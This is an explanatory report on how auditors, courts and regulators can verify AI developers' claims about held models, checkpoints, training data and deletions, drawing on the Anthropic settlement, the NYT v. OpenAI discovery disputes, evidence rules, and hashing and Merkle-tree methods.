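# How auditors can verify which models, checkpoints and training data an AI developer holds

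## The claims an auditor is asked to check

Outsiders seldom see the files that hold an AI company's models and training data. Courts, regulators and evaluators know about them mostly from the company's own statements, for example that it holds a certain model, trained it on certain data or has deleted something. Verification means checking such statements against evidence that the company could not easily have made up. This report calls the company the developer and whoever does the checking the auditor, though technical papers usually call them the prover and the verifier.

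A copyright case shows how much can depend on a developer's word. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, two collections of pirated books. Authors sued, and the parties settled for $1.5 billion. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the downloaded files, and any copies that originate from them, within thirty days of final judgment, and then to send the authors' lawyers a written certification. Anthropic also represents in the agreement that no portion of either collection was in the training corpus of any of its commercially released language models.

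The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that the judge approved the settlement and entered final judgment on July 20, 2026, which set the deadline for destroying the files at August 19. Two appeals followed, but Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026) describes them as challenges to the lawyers' fees only, so the duty to destroy the files stands. The authors' lawyers receive only a letter certifying the destruction, and the clause gives them no right to inspect Anthropic's storage. It also exempts anything the company is legally required to preserve, so Anthropic could certify destruction in good faith and still hold some of the files. The court kept jurisdiction to enforce the settlement, but the lawyers would first need a reason to doubt the letter, which is unlikely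 to come from the letter itself.

### Five kinds of claim

These claims differ in what would count as evidence for them. The simplest is that the developer holds a particular file. A developer makes this claim when a judge has ordered it to preserve a dataset, or when an evaluator asks whether the model version tested last spring still exists.

A developer makes an identity claim when it says, "This is the model we tested and released." *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how such a claim can fail. An auditor correctly certifies that a model has some property, but the provider then deploys a different model, and users have no way to tell.

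Claims of history are about the past, such as "this model came from this data." An auditor cannot easily check them by repeating the training. Aguirre and Millet point out that the same code and data can produce different weights on each run, so a mismatch would not show that the developer had lied. They propose recording training as it happens, using a security chip to tie the inputs to the resulting weights. They demonstrated this only for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

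Anthropic's statement in the settlement about the pirate collections is a negative history claim that covers only commercially released models. The court found in 2025 that the company had trained various language models on subsets of both collections. The statement and the finding can both be true if those models were never commercially released, so an auditor who tested the wrong set of models would reach the wrong conclusion.

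An auditor may also be asked to check claims of deletion ("we no longer hold it") and completeness ("this is everything"). Other claims often depend on completeness. For example, nobody can certify that every copy was destroyed without knowing what copies existed. In the copyright case, Anthropic conceded that it would be impractical even to estimate how many times it had copied each work selected for training.

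### What the files are, and where they lie

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts little by little. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one moment of training, sometimes with the other state needed to resume from that point. Developers save checkpoints at intervals so that they do not lose the whole run if hardware fails. The model the public knows is the last of a long series of these checkpoints.

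The sizes are easy to work out. A model of one trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, takes 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). Resuming training takes more, because the optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to move each weight at each step, keeps figures of its own. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight. In a common arrangement developers store both averages, and a more precise copy of the weight itself, at 4 bytes each. That adds 12 bytes per parameter:

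1 trillion × (2 + 12) bytes = 14 TB

A run that keeps a hundred 14 TB checkpoints fills 1.4 petabytes, which is hard to store without leaving traces in storage bills and records. The weights alone from one checkpoint are easier to store without such traces, since they take up 2 TB and fit on a portable drive.

Training datasets begin as ordinary documents. In the Anthropic case, the books were individual files in formats such as .pdf, .txt and .epub, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced how they were copied. Engineers copied selected books from a central library into a working set, then made another copy with headers, footers and page numbers removed. The cleaned text was converted into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model processes, and these were copied repeatedly during training. A search for the original .epub file would miss the tokenized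 version because the two files have no obvious resemblance. A tokenized dataset of ten trillion tokens, at 4 bytes each, takes up 40 TB.

The authors also argued that a trained model retains compressed copies of the books, and the court assumed this was true in its fair use ruling. A duty to destroy "any copies" could therefore be read to cover the model. When one class member asked for Anthropic's models to be deleted, the judge held that the request went beyond the scope of the settlement (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). An auditor needs to know before starting whether a duty to destroy copies covers the model, because that determines what to look for.

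An evaluation output records a test of a model, including the questions, the model's answers, the scores, the settings, and ideally something that identifies the checkpoint. Ten thousand answers of 8 kilobytes each take up 80 megabytes, which is 1/25,000 the size of the 2 TB model. The files fit on any laptop, and anyone can change a score in them with a text editor.

Copies of all these files spread during ordinary work. A checkpoint is first saved to fast storage attached to the training cluster, the linked computers that train the model. The developer usually then copies it to object storage, a service (often rented) that keeps files by name in very large pools and may hold several physical copies of each. Backups create more copies. Every data center that runs the model for users needs the weights, and if a cloud company sells access to the model, the weights may also be on that company's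 machines. Staff keep samples of data and test results on their own computers. Contractors can hold copies too. The court noted that the firms that scanned Anthropic's purchased books may have made copies in the process.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Developers will rarely hand over a 14 TB file, and an auditor could not compare two of them by eye, so most of the methods in later sections rely on a hash. A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file, and it changes unpredictably if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If an auditor recorded a file's hash last year and gets the same value today, they can conclude that the file is the same. A different hash may still belong to the same model, because saving a model in another format changes its hash.

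A commitment is a published value, usually a salted hash, that binds the developer to some data without revealing the data. The developer joins a random string, the salt, to the data and publishes the hash of the two together:

c = H(salt ‖ data)

Months later, the developer gives the auditor the salt and the data, and the auditor repeats the calculation. If the result equals c, the developer has not swapped the data in the meantime. Without the salt, anyone who suspected that the data was a certain public collection could check by hashing that collection and comparing the result with c.

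Neither device shows the auditor who made a statement, but a digital signature can. The signer uses a secret private key to produce a signature for one exact piece of content, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can test the signature with the public key, and the test fails if even one character of the content has changed. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this text. The text may still be false, but the signer will find it hard to deny having signed it.

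### Why negative claims are harder

If an auditor has a trusted hash of a file, verifying that the developer holds that file is close to a solved problem. The developer needs to produce only that file, and the auditor then hashes it and checks that the result matches the trusted hash.

A completeness claim means that every file the developer holds is on the list, whereas a possession claim means only that the developer holds a file with hash h. One unlisted file disproves a completeness claim, but no number of listed files can prove it. Deletion claims have the same problem, because no file or hash can show that another copy does not exist elsewhere.

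*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes an asymmetric burden of proof. The paper is about agreements between states, but its reasoning also applies to companies. A state can show that it has a capability by using it, but to show that it lacks one, it may have to supply a great deal of evidence of several kinds. Similarly, it can give a credible account of what a known team is working on, but will find it much harder to show that no other team exists.

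In their account, inspectors cope partly by starting from declarations, in which the party under inspection lists its sites, machines and activities. Inspectors can then check each entry. They also search for omissions and inconsistencies, which may reveal undeclared items and discourages people from leaving things out. They also track inputs that exist in known and limited amounts, especially computing power. The more of it they can account for, the less remains for anything undeclared.

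Suppose a developer owns 100,000 AI chips and the auditor can account for 97 percent of their running time over a year. Any other training on those chips used at most the remaining 3 percent. That is still about 26 million chip-hours, enough for a serious training run, so this limit is useful only when the unexplained share is very small. It also fails if the company has chips the auditor doesn't know about. Harack and colleagues concede that secret chip production poses the same problem, but add that the money and skill a country puts into known production leave less for secret production.

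This kind of accounting works much better for training than for storage, because training a model takes a lot of computing power and keeping one takes hardly any. For example, a copy of the 2 TB model on an unplugged drive uses no chip-hours.

Claims about identity and history fall in between. Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but the auditor must still connect the file to the service that users reach. Good records can support a developer's claim that it trained a model on particular data, but the claim that it used no other data is another completeness claim.

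### Who is asking

How much of this difficulty an auditor can overcome depends on what access they can demand and how hard the developer might try to mislead them.

An expert in a lawsuit can rely on the court's power to make the parties answer questions and produce files, and to punish them if they do not. But the opposing party has good lawyers and an incentive to disclose as little as it can. In the copyright case against Anthropic, the company produced a spreadsheet showing the make-up of its training data mixes and then took it back. The judge ruled in June 2025, while the dispute over the spreadsheet was still pending, and held the gaps in the record against Anthropic, which bore the burden of proof on fair use. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that news organizations in another case asked a judge to sanction OpenAI. They accuse it of deleting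 ChatGPT conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their articles. These are only allegations, but they illustrate how an expert can miss evidence because a court can compel only what somebody knows to ask for.

A voluntary outside evaluator has no such power and works under a contract. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance, with auditors relying more heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels. They place the best current practice at level 1. Level 2 gives auditors more access and makes them less reliant on the company's statements. Only at the top could an auditor rule out materially significant deception, and they consider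 levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organizationally feasible. The usual evaluator today is therefore fairly well placed to catch honest mistakes but would struggle to detect determined deception.

An inspector under an agreement between rival states starts by assuming that the inspected state is determined to lie. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for methods that would work even against a state set on concealing violations. It divides the task into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing are what the state says they are and checking that there are no undeclared ones. The inspector cannot simply ask to see everything, because openness that would prove compliance may also expose military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors out of concern that they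 would reveal the workings of his security apparatus.

An inspector of this sort does not expect certainty either. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz defended a missile treaty with the Soviet Union by testifying that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" and arguing that the treaty's successive layers of procedures were enough. Baker and colleagues also propose six layers, ranging from security features inside AI chips to interviews with staff. Many of the technical ones do not exist yet or have never been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start soonest, but how well they would work depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

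## Getting access and preserving the evidence

Hashes and statistical tests work only on files that still exist and that the auditor can access, so the auditor's first decisions limit what every later test can show. The auditor starts by writing down the exact claim and the dates it covers, then asks for an inventory and has the developer stop automatic deletion. Next, the auditor chooses whether to take a copy of the files or inspect them on the developer's own systems. Someone has to record who handles each file, starting with the first.

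All of these steps have proved difficult in *New York Times v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2023. The Times and several other news publishers accuse OpenAI of copying their articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and of letting ChatGPT repeat them to users. The fullest account of the dispute over evidence is the publishers' motion for sanctions, filed on July 9, 2026 (News Plaintiffs, 2026). It gives only the publishers' side, and much of the key testimony is redacted.

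### The exact claim and the inventory

Auditors can check a claim once it specifies the model versions, the data, the stage of training and the period. Loose wording helps the developer. When the Times asked in February 2024 for documents about the use of its content in training or fine-tuning, OpenAI offered to let it inspect the pretraining data for ChatGPT's models "that it locates after a reasonable search". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so the offer would exclude data used only in fine-tuning. It would also exclude data used only for models that never ran in ChatGPT.

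OpenAI has since been much more specific, telling the court that it did not fine-tune GPT-3 on the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a published collection of the newspaper's articles, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). An auditor can investigate this statement because it names one model, one dataset and one stage of training. It does not rule out that GPT-3 was pretrained on the same articles.

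The inventory should list every place where relevant files might be, who controls each one, and when its contents expire. Brundage and colleagues note that developers keep several checkpoints, variants made after training, internal research models, preview builds for partners, and custom weights on customers' machines. The inventory should also include the raw, cleaned and tokenized versions of the data, along with any search tools and search results the developer already has.

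At a September 2024 hearing in the OpenAI case, the company told the court that it did not currently have tools to search its training datasets efficiently. The News Plaintiffs say this was false because an internal effort named Project Giraffe had already produced ways to search training data and chats for text the models might repeat. OpenAI had first mentioned the name to them in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email. OpenAI replied that the tool did not do what the plaintiffs were asking for, and later said that Giraffe addressed a different but closely related question.

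Giraffe staff had also gathered 78 million ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI resisted handing over. In May 2026, after the court had ordered production, OpenAI said the dataset had been open to inspection since April 2025 on a machine set up for the case. If so, the publishers had access to the evidence for a year without knowing it. They could have learned of it from an inventory listing each dataset's name, size, source and purpose.

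### Stopping deletion

Evidence can be lost without anyone deciding to destroy it, because training software commonly removes older checkpoints to save space and cloud storage can delete files once they reach a set age. In a lawsuit, the usual remedy is a litigation hold, an instruction to suspend automatic deletion of anything relevant. A contract audit needs an equivalent clause. The auditor should also ask the engineers to show the changed settings, because instructing staff to keep files does not turn off automatic deletion. The most important files can go into write-once storage.

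According to the publishers, OpenAI keeps chat logs in searchable form for 30 days and then deletes or compresses them. The publishers asked for a preservation hold in January 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang (2025) writes in the *Order* of May 13 that she first refused "wholesale preservation" and asked about ways to segregate the data. But the May order required OpenAI to preserve and segregate, from then on, all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

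OpenAI objected that this meant keeping chats that users had chosen to delete. Law360's *OpenAI* (2025) reports that the company called the demand an "unprecedented" privacy violation. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If that inference is right, the deleted chats differ from the surviving ones, and a later sample of only the surviving chats could be unrepresentative.

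OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, TechRound reports. But the programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that logs already saved stayed accessible, and that OpenAI had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged.

The two sides still disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the order while it was in force. The publishers allege that deletions continued. At a hearing in February 2026, the magistrate judge spoke of an "ongoing issue" over how and whether the company had complied, expressing doubt without making a finding. A hold has to bind both parties, because either may be accused of deleting evidence. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* asserts that the Times secretly deleted evidence of its internal use of OpenAI's models.

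### A copy or a supervised inspection

The classic forensic method is the full disk image. An examiner connects the drive through a device that blocks writing to it and copies every bit, including the space where deleted files may remain. They then hash the original and the copy to confirm that they match, and work only on the copy.

This suits a laptop. It rarely suits cloud storage, which has no single drive to image. The provider spreads each file over many disks and shares those disks among customers, so the developer itself cannot reach the leftover space where its deleted files once lay. Size is another obstacle. Copying the 1.4-petabyte run of checkpoints described earlier over a dedicated link of 10 gigabits per second would take about 13 days:

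1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second ≈ 1.1 × 10⁶ seconds

Other systems would keep changing while a disk was being imaged, so auditors usually settle for selected files with their hashes, a snapshot (a frozen view of a store at one moment), or a listing of what the store holds. These are quicker to collect, but auditors lose the chance to recover deleted data that a disk image may still contain.

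Alternatively, auditors can examine the files where they are, which protects the developer's secrets but leaves the auditor dependent on the developer's machines. OpenAI proposed this in September 2024. The publishers' lawyers and experts would travel to a room in San Francisco and use laptops provided by OpenAI to search the training data, which was held on virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The News Plaintiffs reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also said that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches already running.

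On November 20, 2024, lawyers for The New York Times told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased all of their programs and search results from one of the virtual machines. OpenAI says the Times had asked for a change to the setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using to store its searches. It also says that "no actual data was lost" and that the Times needed only to run the searches again.

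Both accounts describe a change on an OpenAI-run machine that damaged the publishers' saved work, and the publishers did not claim that training data had gone missing. The two sides disagree about how much work was lost and who caused the loss. An inspection agreement can guard against such losses and disputes by letting the auditor keep scripts and results elsewhere and requiring a written log of every change to the machine. The publishers could point to neither safeguard, and they spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run.

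Brundage and colleagues propose an inspection environment in which the developer cannot watch or influence the tests. They cite trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which secure hardware protected both sides' secrets, though only on small systems not used in production.

### The 20 million chats

Nobody could read tens of billions of chats, so the parties turned to a sample. The publishers asked for 120 million chats, OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted. The National Law Review reports that in October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to run keyword searches and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. This would have been much weaker evidence, because a keyword search finds only what the chosen words match, and without the other chats nobody can calculate how often ChatGPT repeats an article.

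The magistrate judge ordered the full sample. OpenAI (2025) argued in a December brief that disclosure on this scale was incompatible with the rule that discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, must be proportionate. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the protections Stein relied on: the cap of 20 million chat logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order already in force.

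OpenAI had meanwhile delivered the sample in December, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. The magistrate judge called the redacted sample "unusable". OpenAI delivered a less redacted version on January 22, 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering facts.

Missing records are harder to fix than redactions, which can be undone. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected chats because it had deleted them after the selection, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They complain that the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages, the kind of chat in which they would expect to find their articles.

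How much this matters depends on what the lost chats contained. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample of 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors, or 1.2 per million. If the roughly 1.7 million missing chats had the same rate, they contained about two more. If people who delete chats are ten times as likely to have extracted an article, the missing chats contained about 21, and the true count would be nearly double. Nobody can determine from the sample which is right. An auditor can avoid this problem by copying the records on the day they are selected and arguing about redactions afterwards.

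A sample must also come from the right period. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter that blocks the repetition of protected text. A low rate of copying after the filter was installed is weak evidence that the rate was low before.

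### Chain of custody and the rules of evidence

Evidence that has passed through several hands is worth little if nobody can explain what happened to it on the way. A chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. For a digital file, each entry should give:

- the system and path the file came from, and the time of copying
- the tool and settings that made the copy
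- the hash before and after the transfer
- the people who released and received it

If the auditor later filters the file or converts its format, the record needs the new hash and the exact steps taken. If a supervised inspection leaves the auditor with no file to take away, the record consists of the queries, their results and the state of the machine that ran them.

US courts first ask whether the evidence is authentic. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the party offering an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. For machine records, a witness can do this by describing the system that made them and showing that it gives accurate results. Since December 2017, parties have been able to use a written certificate from a qualified person instead of that witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, such as a storage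 system's log of deletions. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the qualified person typically certifies that the hashes of the original and the copy match. The party using a certificate must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge it.

Authentication can show that a record is genuine, but it doesn't show that the record is accurate or complete. A certified deletion log may still contain wrong entries, and there may be a second log elsewhere.

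An expert who draws conclusions from the evidence must also satisfy Rule 702, under which the party calling the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges have asked whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, and whether other specialists accept it. Hash comparison passes easily, but newer statistical tests on model weights have a shorter record, so an expert who uses one should expect to defend its error rate on models like the one in dispute.

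### Penalties for lost records

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic records it should have kept for litigation, but only if it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them and they cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. Harsher penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost records were unfavorable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the case against that party.

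The publishers' July 2026 motion relies on this rule and on Rule 37(b), which allows sanctions for disobeying a court order. They ask the judge to bar OpenAI from using the 20-million sample, to find that the logs show substantial and systematic repetition of their articles (or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly), and to instruct the jury accordingly. They also ask for their costs. Authors in the same litigation planned a separate motion over book datasets that OpenAI deleted.

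OpenAI's spokesperson called the charges "blatantly false allegations" (Associated Press, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). In its formal answer in August, the company accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also argued that the practices at issue were routine in heavily litigated cases (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

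The magistrate judge found that objections and unresponsive answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning of OpenAI's witness, and ordered a second session. Nobody has found that OpenAI lied about its search tools or destroyed logs to hide them. In March the magistrate judge put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions. No ruling on the July motion had surfaced by late October, when OpenAI was still relying on the sample.

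The motion may be weakest on the deletions before May 2025. The publishers argue that OpenAI had to keep relevant logs from the day the Times sued, but the court refused a blanket hold in January 2025, so OpenAI can argue that its steps until then were reasonable. Deletions after the May order would be much harder to excuse. The publishers also face a difficulty with the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI allegedly compressed, because Rule 37(e) does not cover records that a party can still restore.

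### Records the law requires developers to keep

Outside litigation, auditors can't count on AI laws to make developers keep the necessary files. As of December 2026, these laws mostly require documents about models.

The EU's AI Act imposes the widest documentation duty. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to document training and testing, keep the documentation current, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation must describe where the training data came from and how the provider selected it. A provider based outside the EU generally needs a representative there, who must keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years.

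California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on new models. If a developer redacts a published document to protect trade secrets or security, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a summary of their training data but sets no period for keeping the data. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

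None of these laws makes a developer keep every checkpoint or a full copy of its training data. An auditor who expects to need them has to secure them by contract or court order, preferably before training starts.

### What different levels of access support

For voluntary audits, Brundage and colleagues specify the access auditors get at each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

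| Level | Time and likely cost | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several model versions; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of logs and training data; computing records; staff interviews | Hidden training runs, unsampled problems and sophisticated fraud |
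| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All model weights; training data; detailed logs; authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring or hardware, and collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new evasion methods and unknown flaws in cryptography |

At AAL-2, auditors can confirm that the model they test is the one the company deploys. Only at AAL-3 can they check whether the developer has declared every major training run, and even then the check depends on good accounts of computing use. If a company withholds access without adequate reason, the paper recommends drawing an adverse inference, much as a judge may when records have been destroyed.

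Even good access does not help outsiders much if the evidence stays secret. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a developer's internal training records match the developer's account of a model, but the developer redacts those records from the published report to protect trade secrets. The evaluator can vouch for its reasoning and the records it read, but not for records it never received, and readers must take the redacted part on trust. If the developer also publishes a cryptographic commitment to the redacted records, a regulator or court can at least confirm later that it is looking at the same files.

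## Hashing models, datasets and evaluation files

A court or regulator can confirm years later that it has the right files only if somebody recorded their hashes at the time. The usual record is a manifest, a signed list of files with their hashes, sizes and roles. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Forensic Use of Hash Values and Associated Hash Algorithms* (2018) describes a simple unsigned version. Examiners write the hashes of all their result files into a text file, usually called hashes.txt, then hash that file and put that hash in their report. If anyone later changes a result file, its hash no longer matches the list, and if they update the list, the list's hash no longer matches the one in the report.

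A manifest for a large model works the same way, but the developer and the auditor must agree on more details beforehand so that they both get the same hash from the same files.

### Building a manifest

SHA-256 is a sensible default hash function. The manifest should name the function used, since a reader in ten years may not be able to guess it.

Next they decide which files belong to the model. Developers split large checkpoints into files called shards. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, recommends shards of about 20 gigabytes, so a 2-terabyte checkpoint would have about a hundred. The model also needs a configuration file, which describes its structure, and a tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, so the manifest should list these too. When Red Hat's engineers signed a small model, deleted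 only its configuration file and reran the check, the check failed.

The order of the files matters because the final value depends on it. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) sort the files alphabetically by their full path. To save time, their software also cuts big files into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel, and then hashes the list of results:

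H( H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ) )

A hash computed from the hashes of a file's chunks differs from the plain SHA-256 hash of the whole file, and it changes with the chunk size. An auditor who doesn't know the chunk size (1 GB by default) could mistake an exact copy for an altered one, so the manifest must state the chunk size.

Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed the 2,276 GB of files in Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on a server with 128 virtual processors. Hashing took about 32 minutes, and signing took another 0.6 seconds. At the same speed, one such server would need 3.3 hours to hash a 14 TB checkpoint and two weeks to hash the 1.4-petabyte run of a hundred checkpoints. It is easier to hash each checkpoint as the training software saves it. In their tests, hashing a 1 TB file took 19 percent as long as saving it.

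A dataset needs separate manifest entries for its raw, cleaned and tokenized versions, because the hashes alone don't show that the versions are related. The manifest should also list the cleaning code and the tokenizer, so that the auditor can process a sample of raw documents and check whether the result matches the tokenized files. If anyone is likely to ask about single documents, the developer should hash each document separately. To record the order in which the data was used in training, the developer needs further hashes tied to the training run.

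For an evaluation, the manifest covers the output files, the grading code and the hash of the checkpoint that was tested. Without the checkpoint's hash, the scores could belong to any model. A program that opens and resaves a text file may change the line endings or reorder the fields, which would change the file's hash, so the developer should hash the files exactly as the test software wrote them.

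### Merkle trees

Sometimes an auditor needs to check only one piece of a file, and the developer does not want to reveal the rest. The developer can then use a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single top value commits to many items and allows a short proof that one item is among them.

Take a file of four chunks. The developer hashes each chunk to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, which are the leaves of the tree. It then hashes them in pairs, and hashes the two results together:

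h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)  
h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)  
top = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

To prove that the third chunk belongs to the file, the developer gives the auditor that chunk, its position, and the two values h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes the chunk to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂. If the result equals the top value in the manifest, the chunk was in the file when the developer made the tree. In practice, the software puts one marker in front of chunks and a different one in front of pairs before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a chunk.

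Each extra level doubles the number of chunks the tree can hold, so proofs stay short even for huge files. For a 2 TB checkpoint in chunks of 4 mebibytes (MiB), or 4,194,304 bytes:

2 × 10¹² ÷ 4,194,304 ≈ 477,000 leaves  
2¹⁸ < 477,000 < 2¹⁹, so the tree has 19 levels above the leaves  
19 hashes × 32 bytes = 608 bytes

The same arithmetic gives these figures for the other files described earlier:

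| Files | One leaf is | Leaves | Levels | Size of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 2 TB | 4 MiB | 477,000 | 19 | 608 bytes |
| Full checkpoint, 14 TB | 4 MiB | 3.3 million | 22 | 704 bytes |
| Tokenized dataset, 40 TB | 4 MiB | 9.5 million | 24 | 768 bytes |
| Evaluation, 10,000 answers | one answer | 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |

The developer puts the top value in the manifest and signs the manifest. If it later swaps a chunk, a document or a test answer, the recomputed top value will no longer match the signed one.

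A developer can also use a tree to prove that an entry is absent, if each entry's position depends on its content. The developer shows what is at the position the entry would have to occupy. Meiklejohn and colleagues designed a version for training data that reveals almost nothing about the other entries. In their test with existing software, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and making or checking a proof took tens of microseconds.

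A newspaper could use such a proof to learn whether an article was in a declared dataset, but the proof covers only the exact bytes being checked. A copy of the article with one extra space is a different entry. Meiklejohn and colleagues also warn that the commitment does not prove that the developer trained on the listed data. A developer could leave the disputed articles out of the list, train on them anyway, and then truthfully prove that they are not on it.

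### Two files with one hash

Everything above assumes that two different files will not have the same hash. Cryptographers split this assumption into two properties. A hash function has second-preimage resistance if nobody can find a different file with the same hash as a given file. It has collision resistance if nobody can find any two different files with the same hash. Collision resistance is harder to achieve because an attacker can choose both files. For SHA-256, trying files at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a second preimage but only about 2¹²⁸ to find a collision.

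Researchers published a practical way to make collisions (different files with the same hash) for MD5, an older hash function, in 2004, and for SHA-1 in 2017. The Hacker News (2022) repeats an example from the SHA-1 researchers in which someone prepares two rental agreements with different rents but the same hash. If the tenant signs the one with the lower rent, the signature is also valid for the one with the higher rent.

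Forensic examiners have continued to use MD5 and SHA-1 despite the known attacks. SWGDE, a working group that publishes guidance on digital evidence, accepted them in 2019 for checking that evidence has not changed, but not for digital signatures. In *MD5 and SHA-1 Still Used in 2018*, Schneier (2018) called a draft of this position "technically correct", because the attacks do not let anyone create a file with the same hash as an existing one. This protection, called second-preimage resistance, is enough when police seize a drive and hash it themselves, because a forger would have to produce altered data that matches the hash they recorded.

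In an AI audit, by contrast, the developer has usually made the files and often the hashes as well. It could prepare two files with the same hash before the audit begins, show the auditor one and use the other. Auditors therefore need a collision-resistant hash function, which MD5 and SHA-1 are not. The Netherlands Forensic Institute recognizes a similar exception in its own work. Because the creator of a harmless-looking file may also have made an incriminating one with the same hash, the institute advises examiners to dismiss files as irrelevant only if they come from a known and trusted source.

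The remedy is to use SHA-256 or the newer SHA-3. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to end all use of SHA-1 by the end of 2030. If old records contain only MD5 or SHA-1 values, the auditor can hash the surviving files again with SHA-256 so that any later change can be detected. The old values are still good evidence that the files were not accidentally damaged, but weak evidence that the developer did not substitute them, because it could have prepared two files with the same hash in advance.

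As of December 2026, there is no known practical attack on the full SHA-256. The function scrambles its input in 64 steps, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer. In *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached 37 steps, after the record had stood at 31 for more than a decade. A security executive quoted in 南's *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试* (2026) knew of no public evidence that AI can speed up a brute-force search against SHA-256. The executive estimated that a quantum computer making a trillion attempts a second would need about 800 million times the age of the universe to find an input that matches a known hash.

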